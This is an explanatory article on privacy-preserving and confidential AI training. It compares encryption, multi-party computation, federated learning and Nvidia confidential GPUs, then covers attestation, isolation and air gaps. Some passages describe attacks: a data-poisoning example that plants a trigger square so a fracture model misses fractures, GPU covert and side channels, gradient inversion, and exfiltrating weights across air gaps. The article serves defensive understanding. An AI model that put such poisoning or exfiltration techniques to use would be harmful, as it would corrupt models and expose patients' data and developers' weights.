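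The hospitals' own agent avoids most of these problems, since its credentials come from the hospitals' server and go only to their systems. Managers can still see from the subject field, minute by minute, what Dr Osei asked her agent to do. A hospital cannot leave her name out, because it has to know who ordered a scan, but it can restrict who reads the log and forbid managers to use it to judge how fast she works.

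## What "encrypted training" can mean

In its weakest sense, "encrypted training" means only that the training data is encrypted at rest (on a disk) and in transit (across a network). The machine's operator can still read the data during training. Protecting data in use, while the program computes on it, is the difficult part.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program runs a batch of scans through the model, measures the error in the answers, works out how a small change in each weight would alter that error (the gradient) and adjusts the weights. These intermediate numbers come from the scans and can reveal them, so protecting the scans alone is not enough. Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, federated learning and confidential computing approach this problem differently, and their overhead varies widely.

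### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The server gets an encrypted result, which the key's owner decrypts.

A toy version of the scheme that Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, build on shows the idea. To encrypt a message m, a hospital picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

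b = a × s + e + 100 × m

where s is the secret key and every result is a remainder after division by 1,000. It sends the server a and b. Let the key be 7.

1. The hospital encrypts 2 with a = 31 and e = 3, which gives (31, 420).
2. It encrypts 3 with a = 58 and e = −2, which gives (58, 704).
3. The server adds the pairs and gets (89, 124).
4. The hospital computes 124 − 89 × 7 = −499, which is 501 as a remainder. The nearest hundred is 500, so the answer is 5.

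A key of 7 would be easy to guess, so real keys consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the small errors stop an attacker from solving for them with ordinary algebra. But the errors build up, much faster with multiplication than with addition. Before they make the message unrecoverable, the server has to run a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping, which allows more multiplications without decrypting anything. The server must also replace functions such as exponentials with approximations made of additions and multiplications.

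In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model this way, continuing the training of an existing model on new data. Their method was eight times faster than the previous best on the same hardware. Even so, one training step on 16 short texts took 650 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and bootstrapping accounted for roughly 60% of that time. The model had two layers, whereas large language models have dozens, and most of its weights stayed fixed. Without encryption, a GPU would need well under a second for such a step, so encryption slows training at least a thousandfold. One pass through 10,000 texts would take nearly five days. Accuracy fell only slightly. The average score on three language tests was 0.746 with encryption and 0.750 without it for one version of the model, and 0.736 against 0.755 for another.

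In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained all the weights of a neural network while keeping them encrypted. The network recognises handwritten digits and has only about 6,800 weights. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on a GPU. In a single run, the network identified 90.35% of test digits correctly, compared with 90.41% for an equivalent unencrypted network.

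Frery and colleagues scaled encrypted training up to a model with a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B, by giving the server less to do. The model is public, so the server only multiplies encrypted data by known weights. The client decrypts each result, does the steps that are hard to do on encrypted data, encrypts again and keeps the newly trained adapter. One step on 16 tokens (word fragments) took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU. At that rate, a million tokens would take almost seven years, though faster chips and many servers in parallel would shorten this.

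*The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates, by scaling up older measurements, that a slightly larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, would take about 2,820 seconds (47 minutes) per training example. Even if Zhang and colleagues' full eightfold speedup carried over, each example would still take about six minutes.

In return, the hospitals don't have to trust the operator or the chip's maker with the scans. They do have to trust whoever holds the key. Mihara assumes a single trusted key owner, but if all the hospitals encrypted their scans under one hospital's key, that hospital could read everyone's scans. The server's operator can also see the model's dimensions, the training schedule and the timing. All three encrypted-training experiments assume that the server runs the training as instructed, even if its operator tries to learn about the data. A server that didn't follow the instructions could return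 a badly trained model.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares and gives them to servers run by different organisations. Suppose one hospital has 37 patients with a rare fracture and another has 58, and they want the total without revealing either number. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 1,000.

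| | Server 1 receives | Server 2 receives | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 612 | 425 | 37 |
| Hospital B | 204 | 854 | 58 |
| Sum | 816 | 279 | 95 |

Hospital A picks 612 at random as one share and calculates a second share so that the two add up to 37. Hospital B picks 204 and does the same for its own number. Each server adds the shares it holds, and only the two sums together reveal the total, 95. A single share could belong to any secret, so the shares on one server reveal nothing about either hospital's number.

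Multiplication is harder. If x = x1 + x2 and y = y1 + y2, the product is x1y1 + x1y2 + x2y1 + x2y2, and computing either of the two middle terms requires a share from each server. The servers therefore have to exchange messages, which they mask with random numbers prepared in advance. Training involves so many multiplications that this communication becomes the bottleneck.

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) measures this for RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model. One step of full fine-tuning generated 970 gigabytes of traffic and took 10 to 13 minutes, depending on whether one uses the stated total or the sum of the stage timings. A complete run on one set of short texts took 66 hours. The paper's framework cuts that to just under nine hours by leaving the model's weights unchanged and having the data owner adjust only a prompt, on its own machine.

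Secure multi-party computation is practical for training small medical models. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three servers trained a model for 20 passes in about 1,200 seconds, or 2,700 seconds with the network slowed to a fifth of its speed. The institutions that supplied the data could go offline after sending their shares. On a separate task, estimating the proportion of leukaemia cells in a sample, the mean error was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary model.

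The security depends on the server operators not colluding. In a two-server arrangement, operators who pool their shares can reconstruct every scan, so renting both machines from the same cloud company removes the protection. The hospitals need operators with separate interests, preferably in separate jurisdictions. Like the homomorphic experiments, *SecP-Tuning* assumes that the servers follow the protocol, and notes that protecting against servers that deviate from it adds considerably more overhead.

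### Federated learning

In federated learning, the scans never leave the hospitals. A coordinator sends each hospital the current model. The hospital trains it on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round.

The changes can reveal the scans. For example, suppose a model computes w1x1 + w2x2 + c from an image of two pixels and is trained to minimise half the squared error. The gradient for each weight is the error times its pixel, and the gradient for c is the error itself. If the pixels are 3 and 5 and the error is 0.2, the hospital sends 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the image exactly.

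A real update mixes many scans and passes through many layers, so an attacker has to search for images that would have produced it. These searches, called inversion attacks, can succeed. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) combines federated learning with homomorphic encryption of part of each update. The hospitals could also split their updates into shares, as in the addition above, so that the coordinator learns only the total.

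Federated learning avoids the enormous amount of computation that encrypted arithmetic requires, but each hospital needs enough hardware to train the model, and these hospitals rented machines because they lacked it. Each hospital also receives a full copy of the model, so the method doesn't work for a developer who wants to keep the weights secret. For a model with 41 billion weights at two bytes each, a full update is 82 gigabytes per hospital per round. Training only an adapter can cut that to less than a hundredth.

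### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, the hospitals release the key to a TEE after it passes attestation, and the processor trains on the decrypted scans as usual.

Confidential computing is the candidate for training large models because it adds most of its delay where data moves from one chip to another, whereas homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation slow down every multiplication. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that, on a machine with eight GPUs, the protection slowed training by 13% for a model with 41 billion weights and by 11% for another with about 43 billion. Both work at Confidential.ai, so independent replication would be useful. They tested only one machine, so their results don't show how much the protection would slow training of the largest models, which need many machines.

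As with any TEE, this approach requires trusting the chip makers and all the code inside the boundary, and side channels remain a risk.

Calling this encrypted training is misleading, because the processor's arithmetic circuits work on plaintext. Asad and Grunseid obscure this when they describe data as "encrypted and integrity-protected the entire time they are on the CPU". An intruder who gets inside a TEE finds the scans, whereas one who takes over a server that uses homomorphic encryption finds only ciphertext. A hospital whose supplier promises encrypted training should ask where the plaintext exists and who could reach it.

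| Method | Where readable scans exist | Who must be trusted | What can leak during training | Cost in recent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | With the hospitals and the key's owner | The key's owner; the server, to compute correctly | Model dimensions, schedule, timing | 650 seconds per step for a two-layer model |
| Multi-party computation | With the hospitals only | The servers' operators, not to collude | Data sizes, timing | 10 to 13 minutes per step for a 24-layer model |
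| Federated learning | With the hospitals only | The coordinator, unless something hides the updates | Scans reconstructed from updates | Near-ordinary computing, but each hospital needs the hardware |
| Confidential computing | Inside the rented processor | The chip makers and all code inside the boundary | Side channels, physical attacks | 11% to 13% slower for models with over 40 billion weights |

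### What the finished model gives away

All four methods protect the scans during training, but the trained model's answers can still reveal the data it learned from. Mihara says that encrypted training does not stop people from inferring things about that data from the decrypted model.

Models are often more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. If an insurer has a customer's scan and the fracture model is unusually confident about it, the insurer can guess that the scan was in the training set and the customer was therefore a patient at one of the hospitals. Researchers call this membership inference. A language model trained on patient letters could reveal more by repeating a passage word for word.

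Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

A small ε means the finished model would have been almost as likely without that person's data, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the customer was in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, nothing the insurer learns from the model can raise that above about 23%. If ε is 8, the odds can rise by a factor of almost 3,000, so the guarantee offers very little protection.

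In practice, the training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. This reduces the model's accuracy, and the loss tends to be largest for rare cases because the model has few examples of them. The hospitals also have to decide what counts as one person's data. If a patient has 20 scans and the program protects each scan separately, the guarantee for the patient is much weaker.

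Differential privacy does not hide the scans from the machine's operator, so the hospitals would need it together with one of the four methods.

### Poisoned data

The four methods keep data secret, but none checks whether the data can be trusted. In data poisoning, someone plants training examples that teach the model to make errors. A corrupt employee at one hospital could add a small white square to the corner of several hundred fracture scans and label them healthy. The model may then miss fractures on any scan with that square but still do well on ordinary tests.

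Secrecy makes this harder to catch. A server that sees only ciphertext or random shares cannot check for odd labels, and a federated coordinator that sees only the total of the updates cannot tell which hospital sent a strange update. In confidential computing, the report can include a hash of the dataset, which shows that nobody changed the scans after the hospitals approved them but does not reveal white squares added before then. Differential privacy limits the effect of one planted scan, but several hundred together can still have a large effect.

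Each hospital can screen its own scans before sending them, but that does not help if the hospital is dishonest. Confidential computing has an advantage here because a screening program inside the TEE can read every hospital's scans in plaintext, and attestation can show the other hospitals that the machine loaded that program. The program will still find only the kinds of tampering its developers thought to look for.

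## How a confidential GPU trains a model, and what it costs

If the hospitals choose confidential computing for their fracture model, a confidential virtual machine protects the scans in the processor's memory. But nearly all the arithmetic in training happens on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. On an ordinary server, the operator's administrators can read that memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and attached devices.

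A virtual machine can safely use an untrusted disk or network card if it encrypts everything it sends there. But a GPU has to compute on plaintext, so it must be part of the protected area. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip, was the first GPU to support this, according to Nvidia's *Announcing Confidential Computing General Access on NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPUs*. Nvidia offered an early version of the feature in July 2023 and later made the feature generally available for one GPU at a time.

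Nvidia publishes only an outline of how the system works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the H100, based on driver code, patents and intercepted messages.

### Starting the machine and checking the GPU

The job begins on a server that holds the scans only in encrypted form, without the key.

1. The operator launches a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor and assigns a GPU to it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a new, temporary key.
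2. The GPU's security processor starts and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before the GPU runs it. Some of this firmware comes from the driver, the software inside the virtual machine that controls the GPU.
3. The driver and the GPU negotiate a shared secret and derive session keys from it. An H100 uses 44 of these keys, of which 32 protect bulk copying.
4. The GPU blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and from most of its control registers, the small storage cells through which software configures a device.
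5. A verifier program in the virtual machine requests the GPU's certificates and a signed report with 64 measurements. It checks the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The GPU signs the report with a key it derives from a secret burned into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The verifier uses its own stored copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

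The hospitals' key server must still decide whether to release the key to the scans. The processor's report alone would not show whether the attached GPU is genuine or has its protections switched on. The key server can rely on the verifier program in step 5, since the processor's report includes a measurement of that program's code, or it can use a remote service that checks both chips. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes such a service, which checks the GPU's report together with the AMD or Intel measurements before the virtual machine receives any keys.

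Either way, the hospitals depend heavily on Nvidia, which makes the GPU, signs its firmware, issues its certificates, publishes the approved measurements and reports revocations. The check protects them against the data centre's operator but not against a dishonest Nvidia. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because that machine configures the GPU and holds the data before sending it there.

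Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, but a training run can last weeks. If Nvidia revokes a certificate in the second week because of a firmware flaw, a job that already has its keys can continue. The hospitals could limit the damage by encrypting the scans in daily portions, each under its own key, and requiring a new attestation report before releasing each key.

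### Confidential Containers and key brokers

Many companies package their programs as containers and use Kubernetes to assign them to available machines. Ordinary containers on a server share its operating system, so anyone who controls that operating system can read their memory. The open-source project Confidential Containers instead runs each pod (a group of one or more containers) in its own confidential virtual machine.

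*NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) describes a design that does this with Hopper GPUs or the next generation, Blackwell. The design uses Kata Containers, software that wraps pods in virtual machines, so the customer no longer has to trust the host's operating system.

A key broker releases a key to a pod only after a verifier has checked evidence from both the processor and the GPU, much as the hospitals' key server does for a single machine. Fortanix (2026), a security company, is developing plugins that connect its attestation and key-management products to Confidential Containers for this purpose.

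A job can use two brokers. Suppose the software company starts from a model that took years to develop and doesn't want the hospitals to copy the weights. The company's broker can hold the key to the weights while the hospitals' broker holds the key to the scans. Each broker releases its key only to a program that its own side has approved, so both sides have to approve the same program. Before approving it, the hospitals should check it for code that copies out the scans, and the company for code that copies out the weights.

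The operator still runs Kubernetes and can start an old version of the program with a known bug. The brokers will reject that version only if the hospitals and the company have taken it off their approved lists.

### What happens in one training step

Once the keys arrive, the virtual machine loads the model onto the GPU and training begins. As far as outsiders can tell, a batch of scans takes the following route on an H100.

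1. The training program reads an encrypted batch from the operator's disk and decrypts it in the virtual machine's private memory.
2. The GPU's software encrypts the batch again with a session key and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of memory that both the GPU and the host can read. Nvidia calls this a bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine, a circuit on the GPU that moves data, fetches the batch, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory.
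4. The GPU runs the scans through the model and computes the gradient on plaintext.

Each encryption also uses a higher counter value than the last. If the operator puts an old batch back in the buffer, its counter value no longer matches and the GPU rejects the batch.

The extra encryption and copying take time. A newer method uses two standards, TDISP and IDE, to let the PCIe hardware encrypt the traffic itself, so that an approved GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Nvidia's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell covers both this method and the staging buffer.

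Several GPUs can each work on a different part of the batch, then average their gradients before changing the weights. If one of two GPUs computes 0.6 for a weight and the other computes 0.2, both use 0.4. A model with 41 billion weights has an 82-gigabyte gradient. If eight GPUs train it using a common method of averaging, each sends about 144 gigabytes at every step. Nvidia's GPUs send this data over NVLink, a direct connection that is much faster than PCIe.

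Gradients can reveal the scans they were computed from, so the connections between GPUs also need protection. Nvidia's GPU generations differ mainly in how they protect these connections.

| System | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used | Plaintext, shielded by the chip's packaging |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext, shielded by the chip's packaging |
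| Blackwell B200 and B300, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Plaintext, shielded by the chip's packaging |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Nvidia promises protection but does not specify encryption |

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. According to the summary of Nvidia's *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*, this mode removes NVLink encryption to improve performance. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. A hostile administrator still cannot read the gradients through software, but someone who managed to probe the connections on the circuit board could.

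The August release notes from Nvidia (2025) list only single-GPU confidential computing for the Blackwell B200. Nvidia now says that the B200 and B300 support it across up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. A buyer should therefore check the supported configuration and software version as well as the chip's name.

Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends the boundary to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes the rack, called the NVL72, as a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including NVLink.

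Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs store data unencrypted in memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor. A firewall on the GPU stops the host from reading this memory. To read it physically, an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny, densely packed wires, with a high risk of destroying the chip. Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks. A hospital may accept that exclusion, but an AI company that fears an intelligence service might not.

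### Checkpoints and the end of the job

Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume after a failure. A checkpoint is as sensitive as the finished model and is usually stored on the operator's disks.

The GPU encrypts the checkpoint with a session key and sends it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts it, re-encrypts it with a storage key and writes it to disk. The storage key has to come from the key server, because the session keys are lost when the machine restarts. After a crash, the new virtual machine must pass attestation to get the storage key and resume training.

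The operator can return an old checkpoint even if it is encrypted, because the file will still decrypt correctly. The job would then repeat days of work or restore a model that the hospitals had rejected. To detect this, the hospitals can keep a hash of the latest checkpoint on their own server and have the training program compare it with the hash of the file it loads.

When the job ends, the GPU has to erase the scans and weights before another customer uses it. Gu and colleagues describe a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the protected memory before the rest of the server can access it.

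### Renting the whole machine

In the arrangement described so far, the operator runs the hypervisor. An AI company with valuable weights may prefer to rent an entire server and manage all the software on it. Engineers call this bare metal because the provider puts no hypervisor between the customer and the hardware.

Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it combines hardware isolation, attestation and access controls on dedicated servers and lets the model's developer manage the software. Nvidia says customers operate and verify the environment themselves and that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

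An ordinary dedicated server keeps out other tenants and the provider's hypervisor. But the provider's staff can still open the case or use the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets them restart the server and update its firmware remotely. Gu and colleagues include this controller among the routes an attacker might use to reach a GPU. A customer should therefore ask which firmware the bare-metal attestation covers, because a promise that the provider is "outside the boundary" doesn't specify this.

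Some of the support is still planned. Sina reports that the AI company Cohere plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into its Model Vault service. The cloud company CoreWeave says it intends to extend Nvidia's latest confidential computing to its machines, including an eight-GPU Rubin server due in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to begin with selected bare-metal environments.

The hospitals probably have little use for this. They would have to maintain a whole server's software themselves, and a confidential virtual machine already excludes the operator's hypervisor.

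### Other accelerators and the bridge from a processor

Large AI companies use AMD GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia GPUs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre where the model runs. A company that protects its weights on Nvidia GPUs gains little if a thief can copy them from another kind of chip.

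Product names can be misleading about what these companies protect. AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on AMD processors, including many with Nvidia GPUs attached, but it does not protect the memory of an AMD GPU. Google Cloud is extending its confidential computing support to its A4X Max machines, but these contain Nvidia chips, so the announcement does not cover TPUs. The six measurements that AWS lists for Nitro Enclaves cover the software image and the parent machine, but not a Trainium chip.

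To get protection comparable to Nvidia's, a customer needs evidence that the accelerator has its own identity key and signs attestation reports. The accelerator must also block the host from accessing its memory and encrypt its connections to the processor and to other accelerators.

If an accelerator lacks these features, a TEE on the processor can receive the keys after attestation, decrypt the model and the data, and pass them to the accelerator. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs contrast this design with native accelerator support in a paper on confidential inference, the use of a finished model inside a TEE. The design protects the weights on disk and on their way to the server, so a thief who copies the stored files can't use them.

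Beyond the bridge, however, the data moves and is stored in plaintext. Its safety depends on the host's software to stop administrators from reading the accelerator's memory, and on the data centre's locks and guards. A company that owns its buildings may accept this, but the hospitals would again have to trust the operator. Training would increase the exposure because scans, gradients and checkpoints would all pass through the unprotected part of the machine.

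### What researchers tested on the H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University also tested what a hostile host could learn from an H100 in confidential mode. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100s, but its confidential mode worked with only one GPU at a time.

The researchers first checked the firewall with a program that read the GPU's whole 16-megabyte block of control registers, four bytes at a time, as a malicious administrator might. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, that fell to 0.02%, and nearly all the other reads returned zero. The firewall hides most of the registers, but 1,042 fields remained readable. Nvidia doesn't publish what these fields do, so the researchers could not tell whether any were dangerous. They ask Nvidia to explain what the fields are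 for and why they need to stay open.

They then examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata is readable, and an attacker could alter some of it |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Larger transfers take measurably longer, which could reveal their size |
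| Reports of memory errors | A pointer shows when a new error occurs, which the researchers consider low risk |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Some queues and completion signals are unprotected, though signatures on commands may block an attack |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands are signed but readable, and completion signals are unprotected |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs | Unknown, because key software is closed |

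The metadata on the first route includes pointers to where each side should read or write its next message. An attacker who can't read or forge the commands could still make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them by changing these pointers. The researchers recommend encrypting the metadata too.

For the second route, they recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Small transfers all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An operator who watched these timings might learn something about the kind of work under way, but far less than they would from seeing a scan. The researchers suggest making the timings constant or adding random delays.

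None of these findings shows that an attacker could read the hospitals' scans or copy the weights. But both travel by the CUDA route, the one route the researchers could not verify. They saw CUDA software obtaining keys for encrypted transfers and inferred that large transfers must use those keys. They couldn't confirm this for every kind of data because the software that manages the transfers is closed-source.

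The closed design also left it unclear which security processor on the GPU handles attestation. Nvidia engineers named one in a talk, but the company's patents describe a different one. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But the discrepancy shows how difficult it is for an outsider to check the system against a specification.

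The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia. They tested one H100 with two driver versions, but did not test connections between GPUs or the newer method of direct encrypted access. Their results therefore provide no evidence about whether Blackwell's encrypted NVLink keeps gradients safe.

### How much time the protection costs

Nvidia advertises that confidential computing runs at 98% of normal speed. Its evidence comes from inference with Qwen 3.5 on a server with B300 GPUs and an Intel processor. The model has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

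Nvidia tested 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous requests. The protection cut throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% with shorter inputs and by 1.0% to 3.6% with longer ones. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of normal throughput. The average loss was 3.9%, which is still small for most users. Nvidia says it also measured the delay before the first word of an answer, but its results table omits this figure.

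For training, which is a different workload, Asad and Grunseid measured larger slowdowns of 11% and 13% on eight B200 GPUs in August 2026. At 13%, a run that would have taken 30 days takes about 34, and the hospitals pay rent for the extra four. The researchers' employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in showing that the protection is affordable, so their figures are somewhat more credible for being less favorable than Nvidia's.

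The cost of another job depends on how much it moves data and whether the GPU has to wait. Let C be the time the GPU needs to compute one step, D the amount of data in the next batch, and B the speed of the encrypted connection. If the program can send the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, the transfer delays training only when

D / B > C

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 scans of two megabytes each, or two gigabytes in all, and the encrypted connection carries 10 gigabytes a second, a speed assumed to keep the arithmetic simple. The transfer takes 0.2 seconds. If the GPU computes for two seconds per step, the next batch arrives long before the GPU needs it, so the encryption causes no delay.

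This only works if copying and computing overlap. Nvidia warns that confidential mode can make the program wait for many copies that would otherwise run in the background. In the example, each step would then take 2.2 seconds, 10% longer. Nvidia describes a fix for one such case in a popular inference program. The hospitals should check that their training software also overlaps copying with computing.

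Text requires much less data. A million tokens at four bytes each come to four megabytes, which would cross the same connection in 0.4 milliseconds. Sending batches to the GPUs therefore can't explain a slowdown of more than 10% in training a large language model, unless the steps are extremely short. Exchanging gradients is a more likely cause.

Suppose the GPUs normally spend a fraction f of each step waiting for data from one another, and encryption makes those waits k times as long. The step then becomes longer by

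f × (k − 1)

If encrypted exchanges caused the whole 13% slowdown, k would be 1.65 if the GPUs normally waited 20% of the time, and 3.6 if they waited 5% of the time. With the same k, a job whose GPUs normally waited for twice as large a share of the time would slow down by 26%. The hospitals can therefore learn more by measuring how long their GPUs wait in an unprotected trial run with made-up scans than by budgeting for a 13% slowdown.

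The processor sends the GPU a stream of small tasks, and confidential mode also adds a short delay to the launch of each one. If the delay were 10 microseconds, a task that lasted 100 microseconds would take 10% longer, while one that lasted 10 milliseconds would take only 0.1% longer. Programs can reduce the slowdown by using larger batches or by grouping many tasks into a single launch. However, larger batches need more GPU memory and can change how well the model learns.

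A lack of GPU memory can slow training much more. When a model doesn't fit on the GPUs, some programs move part of their working data to the processor's memory and fetch it back when needed. Moving 40 gigabytes out and back over the assumed connection would take eight seconds per step. The transfer would take time even without encryption, but encryption slows the connection, which makes this technique particularly unattractive. The hospitals might do better to rent more GPUs or train a smaller model.

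Checkpoints usually slow training less because they are infrequent. A common training method stores about 14 bytes per weight, including the numbers used in later updates, which is 574 gigabytes for a model with 41 billion weights. Copying that out through one connection at 10 gigabytes a second would take 57 seconds. Pausing training once an hour to do this would take up about 1.6% of the time, and much less with eight GPUs copying in parallel.

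The slowdown is least certain for the largest models, which train on thousands of GPUs in many racks. Even a Vera Rubin rack protects only the connections inside it, and gradients still have to travel between racks. The network card is usually outside the trusted boundary, so the virtual machine has to encrypt the gradients before the card sends them. CoreWeave encrypts traffic on its network backbone with a standard called MACsec, which protects against someone who taps a cable but not against the network's operator, because it encrypts each link separately and the equipment at either end handles plaintext. Keeping data from the operator requires encryption from one protected machine to another, and neither the eight-GPU training benchmark nor Nvidia's inference test measures how much that would slow a large training run.

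## Keeping data apart: shared chips, dedicated machines and disconnected networks

Encrypting the traffic between racks hides the gradients from the network operator, but a thief who has taken over a machine at one end can still encrypt the model weights and send them out over the same link. Isolation addresses this by restricting where data can flow, whether or not an outsider could read it.

Anything two systems share could let data pass between them. This table lists the forms of isolation from the most sharing to the least.

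| Form | What the two sides still share | Whom it mainly stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | Operating system, processor, GPU | A faulty or prying program | Bugs in the operating system, data left in GPU memory |
| Virtual machines | Hypervisor, processor | Another tenant | Bugs in the hypervisor, timing of shared caches |
| Partitions of one GPU | The chip, its firmware and its power supply | Another tenant on that GPU | Timing of parts that the partitions don't divide |
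| Dedicated machines | Network, building, administrators | All other tenants | Anything the network carries |
| Separate networks | A few gateways | An outside thief | Whatever the gateways let past |
| One-way links | A link that works in one direction | A thief who needs the other direction | Harmful or secret data in the permitted direction |
| Air gaps | People, the media they carry, the surrounding air | Anyone who can attack only over a network | USB drives, radio, sound |

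### Neighbours on the same hardware

An operating system gives each process its own memory and stops other processes from reading it, but some GPUs have leaked data between programs. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits found that certain AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs did not clear a small working memory between programs. Nvidia's chips did not have the flaw. On one AMD card, a spy program running on the same GPU as a language model with seven billion weights could collect about 181 megabytes for each question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

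An attacker who breaks into one virtual machine still needs a bug in the hypervisor to reach another. But tenants may share the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. If another tenant's work pushes the attacker's data out of a cache, the attacker's next request for that data takes longer. The pattern of delays reveals something about what the other tenant is doing.

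Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one data-centre GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own computing units and its own share of memory and cache. This isolates tenants better than letting them take turns on the whole chip, but the isolation is incomplete. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the partitions still shared a cache used for translating memory addresses, and that programs in different partitions could signal to each other through it. This is a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass messages by a route not designed for communication. To steal the hospitals' scans this way, another tenant would need a cooperating program inside the hospitals' own partition.

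Separate GPUs in one server can also leak information. *Spy in the GPU-Box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023), cited in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, tested a server with eight older Nvidia GPUs. Cooperating programs on two of the GPUs exchanged a few megabytes a second through a cache. A spying program without a cooperating partner learned much less, such as which of several known programs another GPU was running.

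A dedicated machine removes the neighbour altogether. The operator's staff and the network remain.

### Separate networks, one-way links and air gaps

A separate network connects to the outside only through gateways, which check where each message comes from and whether it has an approved form. An intruder who finds a bug in a gateway's software can change what the gateway lets through.

A data diode is a link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, often joined by an optical fibre. In an optical diode, the receiving end has no light source, so no change to software or settings can make it send data back.

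A diode's direction determines what it protects. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an AI terminal that runs its model locally and takes in data through a diode or a broadcast receiver. An attacker could feed the terminal false information but could not get secrets back over that link. RAND suggests the opposite direction for security logs. A server sends its log entries through a diode to a separate network, so an intruder who later takes over the server cannot delete them.

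One-way links are awkward because most network software relies on replies. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat messages or add error correction. A diode also cannot isolate a system that answers questions from outside, since that system has to both receive and send data.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection to the outside, and it may surround a whole network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, describes an air-gapped network that can span several sites joined by encrypted links. It requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, but lists as an open question whether such a link can withstand an attack by a state.

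Signals can cross an air gap. RAND's examples include *AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014), in which malicious software made a computer's display equipment emit radio signals that a phone picked up one to seven metres away. The attacker had to infect the computer first, and the channel carried 13 to 60 bytes a second. Even at 60 bytes a second, one terabyte of weights would take more than 500 years to send. A 32-byte encryption key would take under three seconds at the slowest rate, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt it.

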